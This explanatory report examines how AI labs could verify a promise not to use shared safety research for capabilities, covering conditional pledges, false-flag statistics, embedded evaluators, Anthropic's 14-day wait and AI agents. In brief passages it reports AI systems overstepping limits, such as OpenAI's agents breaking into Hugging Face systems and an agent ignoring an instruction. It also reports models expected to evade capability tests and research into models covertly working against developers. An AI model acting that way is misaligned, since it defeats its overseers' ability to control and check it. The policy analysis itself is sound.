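A conditional pledge binds nobody until enough people have made it. Suppose five labs are considering a promise not to use safety research to advance capabilities, which takes effect when four have signed. If only three sign, they carry on as before. When a fourth signs, all four are bound at once, so no lab has to start keeping the promise alone.

The fifth lab also has a reason to join, because the others won't share their findings with it until it does. This makes a network easier to start than a pause, since a lab that refuses to pause can benefit from the others' restraint without giving up anything. But a conditional pledge doesn't help much after it takes effect. Ben's company could sign, wait for three others to do the same and then secretly use what they share, so the calculation in the two-lab game would still apply.

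Anthropic's current policy contains looser conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither commitment applies when the race is close and one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, which is harder for outsiders to check than a count of signatures.

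*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge for individual researchers. Each would agree to stop working on capabilities for at least K months once at least N employees of every frontier lab had signed. The author does not set K or N and suggests asking researchers what they would accept. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

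A website would check where each signatory works and publish the number of signatures from each lab, without naming the labs. It would reveal the signatories' names only if the pledge took effect. People could then see support growing without their managers learning that they had signed. But the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and people who stopped work could lose their jobs. Foreign researchers on some American visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

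The proposed list of labs includes xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring signatures from every lab protects labs whose staff sign from losing ground, but it also lets the staff of one lab block the pledge by not signing. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long halt would need people from xAI to take part. The commenter also worried that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and the author conceded that researchers' influence may be shrinking.

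Confidential signatures would suit a non-use promise better than they would suit a work stoppage. Dev can decline to use Ruth's signal without walking out, and a threshold of four or five trusted people might be enough to begin. A small network could reach that number through private conversations, without a website.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories agreed on

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" drew many more signatories but does not bind them. They warn that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

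The statement's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't promise to share safety findings or to keep them out of capabilities research. An employee could sign the statement and then use Ruth's signal without contradicting it.

A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 names on launch day, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, relays a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many senior researchers signed, but xAI was notably absent.

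The 70 public comments show large disagreements, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an international slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon become urgent. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to improvising in a crisis.

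They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, feared that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in too few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI opposed slowing down while competitors continued. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge for the same reason.

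Soares, who had proposed the network three years earlier, thought the statement understated the danger. He welcomed the warning about losing control and the acknowledgement that society might need to buy time. But he objected to opening with AI's benefits, and he doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi thought the mild wording was necessary to get so many signatures.

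That trade-off also applies to a non-use promise. A statement that commits its signatories to nothing can attract people who disagree about almost everything else, but it does little to show who would give up a useful discovery. The comments are a better guide. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wished it were harder. Someone organising a network might start by asking him what he would do if a colleague at another lab told him about such an improvement.

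## Checking whether the promise is kept

A network that has found willing members still needs a way to tell whether they keep their promise. In the two-lab game, the promise held only if partners were likely enough to catch a breach, and that likelihood depends heavily on the kind of breach.

After Ruth tells Dev about her training signal, she may want to know whether anyone has leaked it outside the agreed group, who at Dev's company knows about it, and whether anyone there has used it to build a stronger or cheaper model.

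Leaks are the easiest violations to notice, because a leaked finding tends to turn up in a paper, a talk or published code. Ruth could also give each recipient a version with slightly different recommended settings and see which version appears. This wouldn't catch people who explain the idea in their own words.

To show who knows about the signal, Dev's company can keep an access list like Conjecture's and record who opens Ruth's files. These records are good evidence of access to the files, but they can easily miss people who heard about the signal in conversation.

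Use is much harder to show, because an idea leaves few traces. If Dev's company applies the signal, the only sign may be a few lines of code that drop some training examples, among thousands of other changes to the same program. If Ben leaves out a fifth of a model's layers, one number changes in a settings file. If Ruth mentions that three similar signals turned out to be useless, Dev's colleagues could skip six months of failed experiments without leaving any trace at all.

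Even a clear match between a shared finding and a company's new method is weak evidence that the company used the finding, because rivals often discover the same thing independently, as the physicists in New York and Paris did in 1939. A researcher who rediscovers a finding may also be partly remembering something they were told in confidence, sometimes without knowing it.

### Why most accusations could be wrong

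Suppose the members of a network make 100 advances in a year, each of which makes a model more capable or cheaper to train, and five of these advances used shared findings. A reviewer examines all 100 and flags the suspicious ones, which include 80% of the advances that used shared findings and 10% of the rest.

The reviewer therefore flags four of the five real breaches and, on average, 9.5 of the innocent advances, so only about 30% of the flags are correct.

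| Reviewer | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Catches every real breach | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Flags only 2% of innocent advances | 4 | 1.9 | 68% |
| Needs a second, independent reviewer to agree | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

Most flags come from the large number of innocent advances, so avoiding false flags helps a network far more than catching every breach, which barely helps. The last row holds only if the second reviewer is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. Two reviewers who look for similar methods would probably mistake the same rediscoveries for breaches, so the second should use different evidence, such as dated notes.

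The more members keep the promise, the less likely a flag is to be correct. If only one of the 100 advances used a shared finding, about 7% of the flags would be correct. A network that expelled members after a single flag would then mostly expel innocent ones.

Several flags against one company are more informative than one. An honest company that makes 20 advances has an 88% chance of at least one flag but only a 4% chance of five or more. If five of its 20 advances used shared findings, the chance of five or more flags is about 76%. These figures assume that flags are independent, and a company that works on the same problems as its partners will attract more suspicion than the figures allow for. Nobody has measured how accurate real reviewers would be. Still, an honest company is likely enough to be flagged that a flag should lead to questions and should not be treated as proof of a broken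 promise.

### Papers, logs, computing power and colleagues

Publications are good evidence of a leak, but they rarely show whether a company has used the research. Frontier labs reveal little about how they train their models, so Ruth could read every paper from Dev's company for two years without learning how it chooses training examples.

Research logs are more useful. Dated notes, experiment results and code changes show when a team first tried skipping examples. If the team did so before Ruth spoke to Dev, the company has a strong defence. But the company keeps these logs, and someone could add a convenient note afterwards. To guard against this, the company could give a neutral person a cryptographic hash of its logs every week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone edited the file. It can't show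 that the original notes were honest or complete.

Records of computing power, which list how many chips ran each job and for how long, are most useful for ruling out explanations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used such data when it studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the recent acceleration in the models' progress.

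METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If 11 weeks of privileged access leave this much doubt about the largest influence on a company's progress, a reviewer is unlikely to find Ruth's 5% saving in overall results and would have to examine the particular training run.

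Staff can explain the reasons for a decision, which records usually lack, but they are less reliable about amounts. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A network should therefore ask staff about events rather than amounts. For example, it could ask Dev whether his manager asked him about the signal, which he would know even though he may not know how much money it saved.

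### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They could compare logs, computing records and what staff say, instead of relying on what the company releases.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access. Amodei called this the key step for verifying commitments on the pace of AI and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).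 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network).

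Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. This limit matters little for most safety questions but a great deal for a non-use promise. Ana's discovery is about architecture, so an evaluator who can't see the design of Ben's next model can't tell whether Ben left out the layers. Ruth's signal would be easier to check, because it affects how a company selects training data.

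METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish.

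These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

METR's study of Anthropic's progress shows that outside access can be useful, but that little of the evidence may reach the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded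 that the public one understated the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Protecting commercial secrets and avoiding speeding up other developers are both plausible reasons, and outsiders can't tell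 which mattered more for any particular redaction.

An evaluator checking a non-use promise would have less need to publish evidence. Ruth mainly wants to know whether Dev's company used her signal, and the evaluator could answer yes, no or "I can't tell" without describing the company's training methods. Ruth would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, as METR's readers already do.

But the evaluator would have to learn Ruth's signal to recognise it, so one more person with access to a frontier lab's systems would know the secret. Anthropic separates the embedded team from METR staff who work with the company on other projects, which reduces the danger of a leak. If each lab insisted on a similar separation, nobody could compare methods across two companies. A network might allow one person to do so, provided they report only whether the methods match.

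Six people is also a small number for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argued that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. This is a serious problem for an open-ended search, which risk assessment often is, but less so for a network that asks the evaluator about a list of a dozen findings.

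An evaluator's independence is harder to judge. METR takes donations and doesn't charge for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models and choose their own evaluators. A network should probably choose the evaluator itself, because the member under suspicion has the most to gain from a lenient one.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data, model checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training), monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible.

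None of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI uses other companies' safety findings to make its models more capable. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and also plans to test the company's monitoring. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

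The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may have substantive conversations with pre-approved employees but must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

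Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

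These rules would work badly for checking a non-use promise. A company that had used Ruth's signal could reasonably describe its method for choosing training examples as intellectual property. The engineer who knew where the idea came from might not be on the approved list. If that engineer approached the evaluator, the evaluator would have to involve the company before they could talk in depth. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps a little, because repeated refusals would give Ruth some evidence, though not proof.

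Critics differ on how much the programme is worth. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Two weeks later, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he applied part of this criticism to both companies, arguing that even a well-meaning lab with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. The need to protect intellectual property is probably the main obstacle to checking use as well, since a non-use promise covers exactly the findings a company would want to protect.

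### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, five weeks before it announced the programme. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

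The researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers told METR or which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it something that company policy forbids.

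The uncertainty is itself a problem for a network. Anyone who reports misuse of Ruth's signal must describe how a company trains its models, which is almost always confidential. If Dev isn't sure what he may tell an evaluator, he will probably say nothing, especially after seeing three people at another lab lose their jobs. His company has promised not to punish him for refusing to use the signal, but that promise doesn't cover reporting misuse. The company should also name a person he may contact without permission, specify what he may show them, and state that doing so doesn't break his confidentiality agreement.

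In return, a company could reasonably ask the evaluator to keep the evidence on company premises, and ask Dev to use an agreed channel instead of a personal email account. These limits would protect trade secrets without letting Dev's manager decide whether the evaluator hears from him.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has made one commitment that works much like a non-use promise, though it concerns a new model instead of a finding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, describes Anthropic's voluntary commitment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models.

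Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by preventing a model from starting on its successor as soon as it is ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He called the 14 days an experiment, and Anthropic may extend them over time.

During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. The exemption makes sense, because people need to study a new model before they can judge how dangerous it is. But it relies heavily on the distinction between safety and capabilities research, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as which.

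Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 March. On 5 March a safety team asks it to find the training examples that teach deceptive behaviour, and it also discovers something like Ruth's signal. This work is exempt because it is safety research. On 15 March the wait ends, and the capabilities team uses the signal to make the next model cheaper to train. Anthropic has kept its promise, even though the model began helping to build its successor on 5 March. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover what the company later does with results from exempt work.

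Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who has criticised Anthropic before, objects that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check that the 14-day rule is followed, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The developer compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents, noting that one agent ignored an instruction in capital letters. Amodei himself wrote in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

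The objection is right about the published terms, but this promise would be much easier to check than one about an idea, because a model runs on the company's own computers and nobody can use it from memory. Anthropic could record each job that uses the new model, along with the time and the team responsible, and give the list to the METR staff already in its offices, who could look closely at the jobs for which teams claim the exemption. Anthropic could also block capabilities teams' accounts from the model until the wait ends, so that someone would have to get around a technical barrier to break the promise.

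Without such evidence, an outsider can only say that Anthropic has promised to wait. A network could still borrow the rule's structure (a start date, a fixed length and a clear list of exempt work) and add checks on compliance.

### Measuring scores instead of tracing ideas

A regulator that limits how capable models become doesn't need to determine where an idea came from. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on shared thresholds based on a measurable score. Amodei had suggested something similar in September, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Under his checkpoints, a developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

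Scores are much easier to check than the use of ideas, because an outsider with access to a model can run the same test and compare results. One possible score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published figures in November showing how its models' perplexity had changed over time.

However, no single score measures everything that matters. METR warned that Anthropic's capability index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Amodei expects powerful models to get better at evading tests. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold might test a weaker version, so evaluators would need to know which models exist.

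A threshold also differs from a non-use promise in what it forbids. Ben could use Ana's discovery as much as he liked in a model below the threshold, but a model above it would face the same requirements even if every idea in it were his company's own. The two could support each other, since secretly breaking the promise would do less harm if the resulting model couldn't pass the next checkpoint without evidence that it was safe.

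*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the computing power used to train AI and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would track AI chips to enforce the cap. Checks on research would include interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and auditors inside selected organisations.

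The treaty would simplify one part of the problem, because inspectors would only have to establish that someone did forbidden research, not whether the idea came from Ruth. They would still have to decide which research is dangerous, and an experiment on a few chips could escape their notice. Governments could compel witnesses and punish people who lie to inspectors, which a voluntary network can't do. But they would have more to lose if a rival cheated in secret, which Amodei considers a central risk of any agreement with authoritarian states.

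Ruth's signal illustrates why the treaty covers research as well as computing power. A cap on training is less effective if developers keep learning to train better models with the same number of chips. Her signal would let a developer at the cap do the equivalent of about 5% more training, and a dozen such findings would together raise the figure to around 85%. Publishing them would slowly weaken the cap, so a non-use promise among safety researchers could help preserve it.

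### When AI agents do the research

The examples so far have mostly involved people who hear a finding and decide what to do with it, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research. According to Anthropic's own index, cited by Tech Trenches, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

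These figures measure different things, and neither means that AI runs a research programme by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

A promise that binds only people would miss AI agents, which are increasingly important users of shared findings. Suppose Dev asks an AI agent to help him test Ruth's signal on a small model, as his promise allows, and the agent saves a summary in its notes. A week later, a colleague asks the same agent to make the next frontier model cheaper to train. The agent finds the summary and applies the signal. The company has now broken the promise, even though Dev told nobody about the signal and the colleague has never heard of Ruth.

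The network can prevent this accident by requiring a separate workspace for shared findings. Agents that enter it should have no access to capabilities projects, and the company should delete their notes or lock them away when the work ends. Agents also pass messages to each other, so the rule has to cover any agent that receives a summary of the findings.

Training creates a more lasting problem. AI companies may train new models on records of earlier work, and if those records include Dev's tests, a later model may learn the signal. Deleting Ruth's files would then no longer help. The company would have to retrain the model without the records or accept that any capabilities work by that model might use her finding. Members should therefore promise not to train models on shared findings unless they keep those models out of capabilities research.

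Agents could also make it easier to trace how safety research is used. A company can automatically record every file an agent opens, every instruction it receives and every change it makes. If an agent proposes skipping training examples, a reviewer can check whether it had opened Ruth's notes, which is more reliable than asking Dev where he got an idea. Better records would mainly reduce false flags. In the earlier example, cutting false flags from 10% to 2% of innocent advances more than doubled the share of flags that were right.

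Checking the logs works only if they are complete. Dev could type "try dropping the examples the model already knows" without mentioning Ruth, and the log would show an ordinary instruction from an employee. Someone could also run an agent on a system that keeps no logs. Even a complete log of what an agent read doesn't prove that the information influenced what it did.

The volume of records is another obstacle. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site investigating. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often lacked key details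 or were wrong. Searching for one known finding is easier than reconstructing an incident, but a reviewer would still want a person to read the passages behind any accusation.

Agents might help with the oldest difficulty, independent rediscovery. If Dev's company says it would have found the signal anyway, an evaluator could give fresh agents only the company's notes from before March, when Ruth told Dev about it, and ask them to find ways to make training cheaper. If 30 of 50 attempts produced the signal, the company's claim would be quite believable. If none did, the evaluator would have a reason to look more closely, though people sometimes find things that agents miss. The test would be worthless if the agents' model had already learned about the signal, so the company would need to keep an older model.
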